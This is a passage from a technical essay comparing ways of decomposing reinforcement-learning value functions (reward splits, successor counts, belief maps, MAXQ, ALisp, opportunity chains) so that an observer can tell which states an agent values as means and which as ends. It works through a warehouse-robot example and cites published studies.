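The split adds little to this discovery, because a single stored value of 10 would conflict with the simulation just as clearly. The check also requires a model that is more up to date than the critic. A model trained only on runs from before the lock changed would predict that the door opens, so the simulated reward would match the false value.

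Even a perfect simulation shows only the route, not which parts of it matter. It would show the robot charging, the lamp lighting and the parcel arriving, but not that the delivery depends on the battery and has nothing to do with the lamp.

### Looking up the value of the means

A defender of the split could answer that the observer should look up the value of the charger itself instead of searching for the charger in the value of charging. The robot gets no reward for arriving at the charger, yet the charger's value is (10, 0), so all of that value must come from later parcels. An observer with the reward function and a split critic could then identify the charger as a means and parcels as the end it serves. This agrees with a natural reading of reinforcement learning, in which learned values are instrumental and rewards are intrinsic. *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (Aronowitz,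 2024) describes this reading before arguing that it is incomplete.

There is good evidence that critics contain information about means. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, trained an agent to play Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, and smaller rewards and penalties as its health changes. It can mine a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe.

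The researchers took 3,483 moments just before the agent collected its first diamond and edited each one to remove the diamond, the pickaxe or both. In 95.61% of cases, the critic gave its highest value to the version that kept both. A similar test of iron and the stone pickaxe needed to mine it gave the same result in 87.67% of 6,567 cases. The critic had a single output, and nobody had trained it to represent which tool each material needs.

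*Utility Engineering* (2025) describes a comparable test of language models using 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations, two final outcomes and stated probabilities that each starting situation leads to each outcome. The researchers checked whether a model's preferences over the four situations fitted a value function in which only the final outcomes earned reward. The fit was better for more capable models, which suggests that these models value some situations for what they lead to.

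In both studies, however, the researchers supplied the candidates. Naderi and colleagues took theirs from the rules of the game, and the scenarios for the language models already included the links. An observer could look up every state of the warehouse robot, but Crafter's inventory alone has 12 entries. Even if each item could only be present or absent, the inventory would allow 4,096 combinations before counting anything on the map.

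Searching for states with high value and no reward would not reliably shorten the list. In each of 10,000 episodes, Naderi and colleagues swapped the agent's inventory between an early and a late moment. In 89.1% of the episodes, the late inventory lowered the critic's estimate at both moments. Each achievement gives a reward only once, so a full inventory usually means that few rewards are left. Stone can be mined only with a pickaxe, yet a state with stone and a wooden pickaxe typically had a lower value than the same state without the pickaxe. A search for high values alone would therefore miss some of the most important tools in the game.

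A critic with a separate estimate for each achievement might do better, because rewards already collected would lower the estimates for their own achievements but not the estimate for the diamond. Naderi and colleagues suggest replacing the single value with a structured vector, but they did not test a critic like this.

The list of candidates also depends on how the agent divides the world into states. Aronowitz imagines Masha, who has given up religious observance but still plans her meals by asking whether to have meat or dairy. Aronowitz argues that some of Masha's former values survive in the options she considers, even though she no longer endorses them. The argument concerns people and other animals, but a similar problem can arise for the robot. If the robot's state description does not distinguish holding the key from standing beside it, the critic has no separate value for holding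 the key that the observer could look up.

Even with a complete list, the charger's value does not show that any other state's value depends on the charger. For example, one warehouse robot might always charge before delivering, while another always fetches the key. The old key still works, and either robot would deliver a parcel if someone placed the robot at the charger or handed it the key.

| State | Robot that always charges | Robot that always fetches the key |
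|---|---|---|
| Start | (9, 0) | (9, 0) |
| At the charger | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Holding the key | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |

The first robot's starting value comes entirely through the charger and the second's entirely through the key, but every entry is the same for both. Telling them apart requires the policy as well as the values. Naderi and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in the diamond test. It covers only diamonds that the agent can collect immediately, so it does not show how much of the value at the start of an episode depends on getting a pickaxe later.

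The most serious problem arises with terminalized value. Just after the lock changes, the charger and the key look like this:

| State | Reward on arrival | Stored value | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the charger | 0 | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Holding the key | 0 | (10, 0) | (0, 0) |

The lookup uses only the reward and the stored value, which are the same in both rows, so it classifies the key as a means to parcels even though the key no longer leads to any. This is the wrong answer for an overseer who wants to find the robot's continued attachment to the key.

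### When a reward term does identify a means

The split can identify a means that has its own reward term, as it did with the shaping rewards in Lunar Lander. Suppose the robot earns a bonus of 1 for reaching the charger, and the critic has a third column for that bonus. Charging is now worth (9, 0, 1). But the new column contains only the bonus, and the 9 that charging contributes by making a delivery possible is still under parcels.

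A means can acquire a reward even if no designer intends it. Marklund and colleagues analyse systems that learn a reward function from people's choices between short stretches of behaviour. People often choose partly by what they expect to happen next, but the standard learning method assumes that they consider only the rewards in the stretch itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that the learned reward is the value function plus a constant in one simple case, where people compare single moves from the same state, the comparisons connect all the states, and the amount of data is unlimited.

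A robot trained on such a reward could earn reward for reaching the charger only because people knew that charging leads to deliveries. An observer who looked up the charger would then find a positive reward and conclude that charging is an end in itself.

The split also points to a means if only one route leads to a reward. If the warehouse had no key, the robot could not deliver a parcel without charging first, so any correct parcel value at the start would depend on the robot reaching the charger. In Crafter, a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which requires iron, which requires a stone pickaxe. If a critic had a separate and accurate estimate for diamonds, a positive estimate early in an episode would imply that the agent could expect to obtain all of these. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues similarly that anyone who says an agent intends an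 end must, for consistency, say that it also intends the necessary steps in between.

But the observer needs to know the environment to make this inference, because the critic does not store the fact that there is only one route. Even knowing the route is not quite enough, because the lamp also lights on every trip along it. The inference also fails if the critic is out of date. After the shelving falls, an observer who remembers the old layout will see the critic's outdated 9 for charging and conclude that the charger is still the robot's means of delivering parcels.

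## The case for splitting value by future states and events

A critic that predicts only future rewards cannot show whether the robot reaches its parcel through the charger or the key. One remedy is for the agent to also learn which states it will visit on the way. Peter Dayan proposed this in 1993 to help agents adjust when their rewards change, and researchers later adapted it to explain what agents do.

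### Counting future visits

*Successor counts* are the expected number of future visits to each state, with later visits counted for less. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, review their use in AI and in the study of the brain. The count of state x from state s is

M(s, x) = E[ 1(s₁ = x) + γ 1(s₂ = x) + γ² 1(s₃ = x) + … ]

Here s₁ is the next state, s₂ the one after, and 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. This is the formula for value with an imaginary reward of 1 for every arrival at x. The counts therefore obey a Bellman equation of their own:

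M(s, x) = E[ 1(s′ = x) + γ M(s′, x) ]

TD learning works as before, except that each move now updates a whole list of estimates, one for each x. To get from counts to value, multiply the count of each state by the reward R(x) for arriving there, and add up:

V(s) = M(s, x₁) R(x₁) + M(s, x₂) R(x₂) + …

This is the original sum of rewards, grouped by where the agent collects them instead of when.

Like values, the counts are specific to one policy. In a small example maze from Carvalho and colleagues, one state on the shortest path to the goal has a count of 0.16 if the agent wanders at random and 0.66 if it follows the best policy. Under the best policy, the counts for states off the path drop to 0.

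The lamp is an event and not a separate state, but the warehouse robot can count events the same way it counts states. Its counts for its three first actions are as follows.

| State or event | Charge | Fetch the key | Sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the charger | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lamp lit | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Holding the key | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Parcel delivered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Floor swept | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The columns for charging and fetching the key now differ. Adding more reward terms could never make them differ. This is consistent with the value-ambiguity theorem because the agent has recorded more than its values.

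### A table of states by reward terms

If an agent combines the two splits, as Yau and colleagues suggest, each entry is the count of a state multiplied by one term of the reward for arriving there. For charging, the table is:

| State or event | Count | Parcel value | Cleaning value |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the charger | 1 | 1 × 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Lamp lit | 1 | 1 × 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Holding the key | 0 | 0 | 0 |
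| Parcel delivered | 0.9 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 |
| Floor swept | 0 | 0 | 0 × 9 = 0 |
| Total | | 9 | 0 |

The totals are again (9, 0), and the rows now show where the robot collects the reward. But only the delivery row has any value. Fetching the key would give the same two value columns, because the robot collects all of its reward on delivery there too. Multiplying by reward removes exactly the entries that distinguished the two routes.

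The charger appears only in the raw counts, where the useless lamp has the same count of 1, as would any stretch of corridor that the robot had to cross. The size of a count doesn't measure importance either. The charger's 1 is higher than the delivery's 0.9 only because the robot reaches the charger sooner.

Raw counts are still better than searching the critic for states with high value and no reward. They limit the candidates to things the robot expects to encounter, and they would exclude the key if the robot always charges. The observer then has to work out which candidates matter.

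### Belief maps

Yau and colleagues call their version of successor counts a *belief map*. It has one count for every pair of a state and an action, and the agent learns it alongside its action values. When action a takes the agent from s to s′, the update is

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + η [ 1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a*) − H(s, a) ]

H(s, a) is the whole list of counts that follow from taking action a in state s. 1(s, a) is a list with a 1 for the current pair and 0 everywhere else, so a belief map also counts the present step, unlike the robot's tables above. a* is the action with the highest value in s′, which Q-learning also uses for its update.

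Matching the two updates in this way guarantees that, for an agent that stores everything in tables, counts times rewards equal the agent's action values after every update. This holds if all counts and action values start at zero and the reward depends only on the current state and action. The proof is by induction. Both sides start at zero. At each update, the new action value mixes the old value with the reward plus the discounted next value. The new belief map mixes the old counts with the next counts in the same proportions, and adds one visit to the current state-action pair, which is worth the reward just received. If both sides are equal before an update, they therefore change by the same amount and stay equal.

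The guarantee holds during training, even when the action values are badly wrong. That is why the maps could show that the poorly trained blackjack agent overestimated its risk of going over 21. It also means that unsupported value does not show up as a remainder, whether value is split by counts or by reward terms. After the robot's first failed attempt with its old key, the stored value of holding the key halves. The stored count of deliveries also halves, from 1 to 0.5, so the sum still matches the value. The observer can see from the count that the remaining value depends on an expected delivery, and can compare that expectation with what happens at the door.

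The guarantee fails with neural networks because their random initial weights make the two sides unequal from the start. The inductive step also fails because adjusting a network for one state shifts its estimates for others, and nothing keeps the shifts in the two networks in proportion. Yau and colleagues found that their network versions still gave informative maps, but they warn that such maps could attribute the wrong intention to an agent.

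Their demonstrations are small and easy to check. In blackjack the reward depends on the dealer's hand, so they added four end states (bust, won, drew and lost) to make the reward a function of the state. After 500,000 games, the agent's map for taking another card while holding 10 against a dealer's 7 peaked at 20, as expected, since every face card is worth 10.

In another task, a taxi collects a passenger and drives to a destination. The map distinguishes squares the taxi expects to cross empty from those it expects to cross with the passenger on board. Early in a trip, the map shows several possible routes on top of each other, and these narrow to a single shortest path as the taxi nears its goal. In one position, the maps for the best and second-best actions showed different but equally good routes.

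### A changed reward and a changed link

Counts have an advantage if the reward changes. Suppose the company stops rewarding deliveries. The robot replaces the 10 in its reward list with 0, and the value of charging immediately becomes 0.9 × 0 = 0. A reward-split critic could do the same by setting the parcel term's weight to zero, but counts allow finer changes. If the warehouse had two delivery bays and only one lost its reward, the robot could remove that bay's contribution and keep the other's.

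As with a reweighted critic, the result holds only for the robot's existing policy. Carvalho and colleagues describe it as a good first guess.

A changed lock is a different matter. Deliveries are as rewarding as ever, but the key no longer leads to one, and the robot's stored count is as out of date as its stored value. Before the robot gains any new experience of the key, the two changes compare as follows:

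| Change | Correct value of fetching the key | Stored value | Stored counts × current rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries lose their reward | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| The lock changes | 0 | 9 | 9 |

A means valued by counts and current rewards therefore loses its value when the end loses its reward, but not when the means stops leading to the end. In the sugar water experiment, the rats kept pressing for the cue after the sugar water had lost its appeal, whereas an animal that computed the cue's value this way would have stopped.

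People seem to rely on something like counts at least some of the time. Carvalho and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Momennejad and colleagues. Participants first learned two sequences of three stimuli, one ending in $10 and the other in $1. They then saw only the later part of each sequence, where either the two endings had swapped rewards or the middle stimuli had swapped endings. Finally, they chose between the two starting stimuli, which they had not seen since the change.

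Both changes reverse which starting state is the better choice. A learner with stored values would choose wrongly after either change, because it has had no chance to update the values of the starting states. A planner with an up-to-date model would choose correctly after both. A learner with successor counts would adjust to swapped rewards but not to swapped links. The participants adjusted to both, but did significantly better with swapped rewards, which suggests that they combined planning with successor counts.

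Participants might have learned new rewards faster than new links. A further condition tested this by changing only the rewards, so that a previously poor choice in the middle of the task became the best one. Counts learned under the old policy would largely leave out the states this choice leads to. Participants did about as badly here as with swapped links, which is hard to explain by faster learning about rewards. The tasks were only a few steps long, and they cannot show how any artificial agent stores its expectations. But they do show that sensitivity to a changed reward is poor evidence of sensitivity to a broken link, and an overseer testing an agent could easily treat the first as proof of the second.

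### When there are too many states to list

A critic for N states needs N values, while successor counts need an N × N table. The 4,096 possible combinations of items in a simplified Crafter inventory would require almost 17 million counts, even without the map or separate counts for each action. If states are camera images or continuous positions, a complete table is impossible.

One response is to compress the table. *On the Generalization of Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Le Lan, Tu and colleagues, 2022) studies a method that keeps only the table's k strongest patterns (its top singular vectors) and derives limits on the resulting error in value. Those limits don't apply to the count of any particular state, so an agent could estimate value well from a compressed table that no longer had a readable entry for the charger.

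Another response is to group the states. Rangarajan and Rao (2026), in *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations*, cluster the successor table of a 9 × 9 grid and recover its five rooms, which their agent then uses for planning. Grouping produces a short list that people can understand. But if the clustering groups states with similar futures, it could merge the charger with holding the key, since both are one step from a delivery.

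The most common solution is to count features of states instead of the states themselves. *Successor Feature Representations* (Reinke and Alameda-Pineda, 2021) gives the example of a hospital robot that tracks which rooms and beds it visits instead of every possible camera image. The standard method, called successor features, requires the reward to be a weighted sum of the features, so it cannot exactly represent a reward given only when a parcel arrives both on time and undamaged if those are separate features. Reinke and Alameda-Pineda remove this restriction by predicting how likely each combination of feature values is, so the agent can apply any reward function to the combinations.

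Splitting value this way still requires a set of features. According to Carvalho and colleagues, designers usually choose them by hand, though an agent can also learn them. One common objective trains features so that a weighted sum of them matches the current reward. This is a poor way to find means. The robot gets no reward at the charger, so the features can match its reward without including the charger. Other methods learn features that can reconstruct what the agent observes. These are more likely to include the charger, but they would probably include the lamp too.

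### Making the agent act on its predictions

A belief map runs alongside the critic, and in the neural-network version the two can drift apart. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, avoid this by making the agent calculate its action values from the predictions that it reports. Designers first choose a set of events or quantities. One network then learns a *general value function* for each, which predicts its future total under the agent's current policy. A second network, the *combining function* C, turns these predictions into an action value:

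Q(s, a) = C( F₁(s, a), F₂(s, a), …, Fₙ(s, a) )

F₁ to Fₙ are the predictions, and the agent takes the action with the highest Q. During training, errors in the action value adjust only the combining function, while the prediction network learns only from the events. So the agent can't improve its score by turning a prediction of damage, for example, into a hidden signal for something else.

Lin and colleagues prove that a version using tables converges to the best policy if the chosen events carry enough information to calculate the action values and the learning targets change slowly enough. A single prediction of the reward itself would meet the first condition without explaining anything.

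Since C can be any curved function, the agent's preference for action a over action b has no obvious division among the events. Lin and colleagues use a method called *integrated gradients*. It moves in a straight line from the predictions for b to those for a and measures how steeply C responds to each prediction along the way:

contribution of event i = [ Fᵢ(s, a) − Fᵢ(s, b) ] × average slope of C with respect to Fᵢ

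The contributions add up to Q(s, a) − Q(s, b). In practice, the program approximates the average slope from 30 points on the line. A minimal sufficient explanation shortens a long list of contributions.

A learned combining function can do something that counts times rewards cannot. Let x, y and z be the robot's predicted counts for charging, delivering and sweeping, and consider two possible functions:

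C₁ = 10y + 9z

C₂ = 10y + 9z + 9x − 10xy

C₁ and C₂ both give the correct value at every step of the robot's three routes. For charging from the start, x is 1 and y is 0.9, so C₁ gives 9 and C₂ gives 9 + 9 − 9 = 9. When charging is compared with shutting down, for which all predictions and the value are 0, integrated gradients attribute the whole 9 to the delivery under C₁, but 4.5 each to the delivery and the charging under C₂.

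The difference matters when fallen shelving blocks the way from the charger to the bay. Suppose the event predictions now reflect the blockage, so that for charging x is still 1 but y is 0. C₁ gives a value of 0. C₂ still gives 9, and the method correctly attributes all of it to charging. The second robot has a terminalized value, which an observer could see until more unrewarded trips trained it away.

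This depends on charging being on the list. If the designers had included the lamp instead, the lamp could have received the same value. If they had included both, the training data could not have determined how to divide the value between them, because the two predictions were always equal.

Lin and colleagues tested their method on Tug of War, a two-player strategy game they built in StarCraft II. Each player has a base in each of two lanes and spends limited minerals on buildings that produce three types of unit. The agent's only reward is 1 for winning. One version of the agent predicted 17 quantities. Twelve were the damage each type of unit would do to each of the four bases, and the other five described how the game would end. Over ten training runs, this agent consistently reached a win rate of nearly 100% against its training opponent. A network of the same shape that also had to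 pass its information through 17 numbers, but was not trained to predict events, consistently failed.

In one game the agent bought units to defend its top lane instead of reinforcing the bottom one. Expected damage from the enemy's Immortals, a type of heavy unit, contributed most to this choice. The agent predicted that they would do about 80% damage to its top base if it reinforced the bottom lane, and almost none if it defended the top. In another game, against an unfamiliar opponent, the agent had 1,500 minerals and faced a large attack in the bottom lane. It bought a single building and lost. According to the explanation, expected damage to the enemy in the top lane contributed most to that choice. Lin and colleagues concluded that the agent was saving its minerals for a later attack there, and traced the mistake to its training, in which it had never lost to an attack like this one.

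None of the 17 quantities measured minerals, so the researchers inferred the saving from predicted damage and their knowledge of the game. The explanation could not show whether the agent saved minerals for an attack or had come to value having them.

A second version of the agent predicted 131 quantities, including future income and the number of units of each type. In one example it preferred eight buildings that produce Marines, a type of light infantry, to five that produce another unit. It predicted more income after the worse choice because the game would last longer, so a large predicted gain in resources can be a side effect of winning slowly. The number of Marines contributed almost nothing to the preference. The damage they would do contributed more, and avoiding damage from Immortals contributed most. This resembles C₁, where charging gets no credit because the delivery it makes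 possible is also on the list. The near-zero contribution therefore suggests that the agent valued the Marines for their effects, as an overseer would hope, not that it could do without them.

Some of the predictions were not sensible, such as a negative number of surviving units. Lin and colleagues also selected the examples and judged them by their own understanding of the game. They left it to future work to test whether the explanations help other people find flaws.

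### Splitting the prediction by time

A discounted count of 0.9 deliveries can mean that a delivery is certain on the second move or that it has a 90% chance of happening on the first. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* removes this ambiguity by predicting each future step separately. For an event, each prediction is the probability that it happens at that step, and the discounted sum of these probabilities is the discounted count.

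The agent learns them indirectly, by first estimating the expected total over one step, over two steps, and so on. It builds each estimate from the next state's estimate for a horizon one step shorter. It then subtracts the total for one horizon from the total for the next and undoes the discount to get the prediction for a single step. The method can learn from exploratory actions that the final policy would not take, so it can also predict what would follow an action that the agent rejects.

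The researchers tried this on a version of the taxi task with a fuel tank. Each move uses one unit of fuel and carries a 10% chance of getting stuck in traffic. The taxi earns 10 for collecting the passenger and 20 for reaching the destination, and it loses 100 if it runs out of fuel. Refuelling earns nothing, so its value is purely instrumental.

With 10 units of fuel, the taxi most likely collects the passenger at step 4 or 5 and arrives at step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it is highly likely to refuel between steps 4 and 12, and it collects the passenger at about step 18 or later. Even with 10 units the taxi may refuel, because early traffic can make it turn back to the station. An observer can see that refuelling is the means and at what fuel level the agent starts to rely on it.

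The predictions were accurate on average. For refuelling, the mean squared error was below 0.0002, measured against exact calculations over the states from 10,000 episodes. But the largest single error was a little over 0.2, so an individual prediction can be far off. Most errors were underestimates, which the researchers attribute to starting all the estimates at zero.

Timing rules out some candidates, since an event that happens only after a delivery can't be a means to it. It doesn't rule out the lamp, which lights at the same moment as the robot charges. It also doesn't show which means leads to which reward. Suppose two robots each toss a coin to decide between the charger and the key. The first delivers a parcel after charging and sweeps after fetching the key, while the second sweeps after charging and delivers a parcel after fetching the key. Predictions from the start are the same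 for both robots, with a 50% chance of each means at the first step and a 50% chance of each reward at the second. Yet all of the first robot's parcel value comes through the charger, and all of the second's comes through the key. An observer would also need the predictions from the charger to tell the robots apart.

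## The case for splitting value by subtask or by passage through a chosen means

Predicting each event separately did not distinguish the two coin-tossing robots, because it did not link a reward to the means that came before it. Two other ways of splitting an agent's value do make this link. The first divides the agent's future each time it finishes a subtask. It comes from hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which an agent builds a large task out of smaller ones. The second divides the future when the agent first reaches a means that an observer chose in advance.

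### A subtask and what follows it

Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, has a programmer divide a task into subtasks, and those into smaller ones, down to single actions. The agent then learns a policy for each. The value of doing subtask a as part of a larger task i has two parts:

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

V(a, s) is the reward the agent expects while it carries out a. C(i, s, a), the *completion function*, is the reward it expects between finishing a and finishing i, discounted to the start of a.

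Dietterich's main example is a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid. Every action costs 1, delivering the passenger earns 20, and there is no discount. In one position the taxi has to drive one square north, pick up the passenger, drive seven squares and put the passenger down. That takes ten actions, so the position is worth 20 − 10 = 10. MAXQ stores this value in four pieces:

| Part of the value | Amount |
|---|---|
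| Moving north | −1 |
| Completing the drive to the passenger after that move | 0 |
| Completing the pickup after the drive | −1 |
| Completing the whole task after the pickup | 12 |
| Total | 10 |

Getting the passenger is therefore worth −2 in itself and 12 for what it makes possible. Once the passenger is on board, delivery is worth 12 in itself and 0 for what follows, because it ends the task. The value of a means is mostly in the completion part, while the value of an end is mostly in the subtask's own part. A critic that split value by reward source could not separate them this way. For the warehouse robot, charging would be worth 0 in itself and 9 for what it makes possible, and sweeping would be worth 9 in itself and 0 for what follows.

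Fetching the key would also be 0 + 9. The name of the subtask, which the programmer supplied, distinguishes it from charging. The completion value is a single number that does not identify the next subtask. This hardly matters in the taxi task, where only a delivery can follow a pickup, but in a larger task an observer would have to follow the top-level policy from one subtask to the next.

Dietterich also considers a taxi with a fuel tank, much like the one in the test of step-by-step predictions. If the taxi runs out of fuel before the delivery, it loses 20 and the episode ends. A new subtask, Refuel, takes it to a filling station. Suppose refuelling takes four actions and the rest of the trip is then worth 6, while a taxi that skips refuelling runs out of fuel after five moves. Refuelling is worth −4 + 6 = 2, and skipping it is worth −5 − 20 = −25. The reward during refuelling is negative,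 so only the completion part of the value favours it.

However, the penalty for running out of fuel arrives during an ordinary move, so the estimates for single moves would have to take account of the fuel level, even though it has no bearing on which way to turn. Dietterich solves this by having the programmer split the reward as well, assigning the cost of each move to the move and the fuel penalty to the task as a whole. Splitting by both subtask and reward source works better here than splitting by subtask alone.

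### Subgoals that become ends

To learn a subtask separately, the agent needs a measure of success at it. MAXQ uses a *pseudo-reward*, which depends on the state where the subtask ends and applies only inside that subtask. Dietterich usually sets it to 0 for reaching the goal and to a penalty such as −100 for ending anywhere else. Arriving is therefore, by design, an end in itself for the policy that drives to the filling station, whatever the rest of the task requires.

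This causes a problem in a small maze where two doors connect a left room to a right room, and a robot must reach a goal in the right room in as few moves as possible. The goal is two moves from the upper doorway and six from the lower one. If the subtask of leaving the left room treats both doors as equally good, the robot takes whichever is nearer. A robot that starts one step closer to the lower door saves one move getting to the door but then needs four more to reach the goal. Its policy is *recursively optimal*, meaning that each subtask's policy is the best one given the policies of the smaller subtasks it uses, but it is not *hierarchically optimal*, because a better policy exists that uses the same subtasks.

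Pseudo-rewards of −2 and −6 for the two doorways would fix the problem, but the programmer would have to know what each doorway is worth to the rest of the task. Dietterich found such subgoals easy to get wrong. If the subtask for the right room also counts leaving the room as success, the nearest way to succeed from most squares is through a door, and the robot goes back and forth between the rooms forever.

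Dietterich accepts the weaker kind of optimality because a subtask solved without regard to its context can be reused and can ignore much of the state. This approach needs 632 stored values for the basic taxi problem, compared with 3,000 for ordinary Q-learning.

MAXQ also keeps pseudo-rewards out of the larger task. Adding them to the reward would, in Dietterich's word, "contaminate" the values at every level. The agent therefore learns two completion functions for each subtask. One includes the pseudo-reward and guides choices inside the subtask, while the other omits it and supplies the values for the tasks above. Both functions describe the same choices, so once learning has settled, the difference between them is exactly the pseudo-reward the agent expects. An observer could use this difference to see how much of a subtask's local value comes from a subgoal that the designers made an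 end in itself. The difference would not reveal a means that had become valuable by accident, because that value would be in both functions and would cancel.

In some hierarchical agents, a subgoal is both a means and an end. Muñoz, Portugal and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Agent's Decision-making in a Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Scenario*, train an agent whose spaceship has to collect a shield before it enters a wormhole. The agent earns a reward of 200 for collecting the shield and 500 for entering the wormhole with it. The shield is a means to the second reward, but it is also an end because collecting it is rewarded directly.

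### Reward after the subtask

ALisp is a programming language in which a designer writes part of an agent's program and leaves some choices for the agent to learn. Marthi, Russell and Andre (2006), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, explain how it adds a third term to the two in MAXQ:

Q = Q_r + Q_c + Q_e

Q_r is the reward during the chosen action, Q_c is the reward from then until the current subroutine exits, and Q_e is the reward after it exits. For the first move north in Dietterich's taxi problem, these are −1, 0 and 11. The 11 is −1 for the pickup plus 12 for the delivery, so Q_e here is what reaching the passenger is worth to the rest of the task.

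The ALisp agent uses this number when it chooses actions inside the subroutine, so it would pick the better door in the maze without any hand-set pseudo-reward. In a version of the taxi task with two waiting passengers, Marthi and colleagues found that an agent without Q_e converged to a slightly worse policy, which too often took generous passengers to remote places.

But Q_e can be very hard to learn, because it covers everything that happens later and so can depend on almost every feature of the situation. Instead of learning it directly, Marthi and colleagues' agent learns how likely the subroutine is to exit in each state, then averages those states' values in the larger task. The agent doesn't need to learn these probabilities if the subroutine always exits in the same state, as driving to a fixed address does. With a fuel tank, the exit state can vary, because the route affects how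 much fuel is left on arrival. In general, the agent has to track only features that the subroutine can change and that matter to the larger task, which is close to a definition of a means.

*A note on goal-based hierarchical RL* (Murphy, 2026) makes a similar distinction for agents that choose their own goals. Suppose two actions complete the current goal for the same reward, but one leaves the agent near many valuable goals and the other leaves it trapped. A value that includes only rewards up to the goal is the same for both actions, while one that also includes later rewards is higher for the first.

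### Stating the current goal

Rietz and colleagues (2022) added subgoals to reward-split explanations because an explanation of one action is ambiguous if it leaves the agent's later goals implicit. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, give the example of a robot gripper with several objects to its left. If it moves left, nobody can tell which object it is going to pick up. Muñoz and colleagues describe the design by Rietz and colleagues as a high-level agent that learns the order in which to take on a series of challenges, low-level agents that solve them, and decomposed reward Q-learning that provides the explanations.

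Stating the goal would turn the warehouse robot's (9, 0) into "(9, 0), on the way to the charger", which distinguishes charging from fetching the key. But the stated goal is only the one the high-level agent has selected, and it doesn't measure how much of the 9 depends on reaching the charger.

Lu and colleagues remove the ambiguity differently, by making every action a complete attempt to pick up an object. In one scene the robot chose a blue cube, with values of 0.557 for colour and 0.516 for shape, over a red cube with 0.017 and 0.745, because the blue cube's advantage in colour outweighed its disadvantage in shape. The split did not hurt performance in this task, where their agent made the best available choice about 91% of the time, against 88% for ordinary Q-learning. However, the warehouse robot's actions are already this large, and explaining "charge" instead of a series of wheel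 movements does not show what the charging is for.

### Opportunity chains

People often explain an action by a later action that it makes possible. Psychologists call this an *opportunity chain*, in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, a storm leaves water on the road, which enables the ice that causes an accident. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds on this idea. In its first study, 30 people wrote 240 explanations of how agents played StarCraft II, and references to future actions were among the most common elements. One participant wrote that the agent would want barracks so that it could then train soldiers.

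The researchers' system has three parts. A causal graph links the agent's actions to features of the game and to rewards. A decision tree, trained on the agent's recorded choices, stands in for its policy and supplies the reasons for an action. A small recurrent neural network, which is suited to sequences, predicts the later action that the current one enables. An explanation might be that the agent trains marines because it has fewer than the optimal 18 units and because training them enables an attack, whose goal is to destroy enemy units and buildings.

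The researchers tested the decision tree on six tasks. Its accuracy in predicting the agent's next action ranged from 68% for a two-legged walker to 97% for StarCraft II, and it did better than an earlier causal method in every task. These figures measure how faithfully the tree copies the policy. The paper gives no accuracy for the network that predicts the enabled action, the most important part for finding means.

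In a second study, 90 participants watched agents in three StarCraft II scenarios. In two of them, participants then predicted the agent's next action. In the third, they had to help the agent build something and chose their own next action.

| Scenario | Correct with opportunity chains | Correct with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 60% | 38% |
| Rescuing a missing unit | 80% | 62% |
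| Building together | 81% | 46% |

All three differences are significant. Opportunity chains did significantly better than the earlier method's causal explanations only in the building task, where the earlier method scored 50%. Knowing an agent's next need plausibly helps most when the participant can supply it. But the two kinds of explanation also differed in how they explained the present action, so the study does not isolate the effect of naming the later action.

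The main limitation for an overseer is the causal graph. The researchers drew it by hand for every task and concede that this may be infeasible for larger ones. The system's explanations include a predicted action only if it lies on the graph's causal chain for the current action. The graph already contains the fact that barracks are needed to train marines, and the network adds only a forecast of what this agent will do with them. The system would omit a lamp that always lit before an attack because the researchers left it off the graph.

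### Value through a chosen means

A critic could also directly calculate how much of its value comes from rewards collected after the agent first reaches a particular means. The formula is derived from the definition of value and is not a published method. Like Dietterich's proof, the derivation splits a sum of rewards in two, but it does so when the agent first reaches the means rather than when a subtask ends.

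Let T be the number of moves until the agent first reaches the means, and s_T the state in which it does so. Then

V(s) = E[ r₁ + γ r₂ + … + γ^(T−1) r_T ] + E[ γ^T V(s_T) ]

The first part is the reward up to and including the arrival. The second, the *value through the means*, is the agent's value once it has arrived, discounted for the delay. If the agent never arrives, the first part contains all the reward and the second is 0.

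When the means is a single state m, the second part is E[γ^T] × V(m). The factor E[γ^T] is called the *first-occupancy representation*, which *Learning Hidden Subgoals under Temporal Ordering Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines as the expected discount at the time the agent first reaches a state. Using successor counts instead would count some rewards twice, because they include return visits and V(m) already covers everything the agent collects after returning.

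TD learning can estimate the value through a means, U(s), like any other value. After each move, the target for U(s) is γ V(s′) if the agent has just reached the means and γ U(s′) if it has not. Replacing V with V_parcels or V_cleaning gives a separate estimate for each reward term, so a reward-split critic would need one extra output for every pair of a means and a reward term.

The table shows the result of this for five warehouse robots at the starting position, including the two that predicting events could not tell apart. Each pair lists parcels first and cleaning second.

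| Robot's policy | Total value | Through the charger | Through the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges, then delivers | (9, 0) | (9, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Fetches the key, then delivers | (9, 0) | (0, 0) | (9, 0) |
| Does either with equal chance, then delivers | (9, 0) | (4.5, 0) | (4.5, 0) |
| Does either with equal chance, delivers after charging, sweeps after fetching the key | (4.5, 4.05) | (4.5, 0) | (0, 4.05) |
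| Does either with equal chance, sweeps after charging, delivers after fetching the key | (4.5, 4.05) | (0, 4.05) | (4.5, 0) |

No two rows are the same. The split now shows both the reward and whichever preceding means the observer has named.

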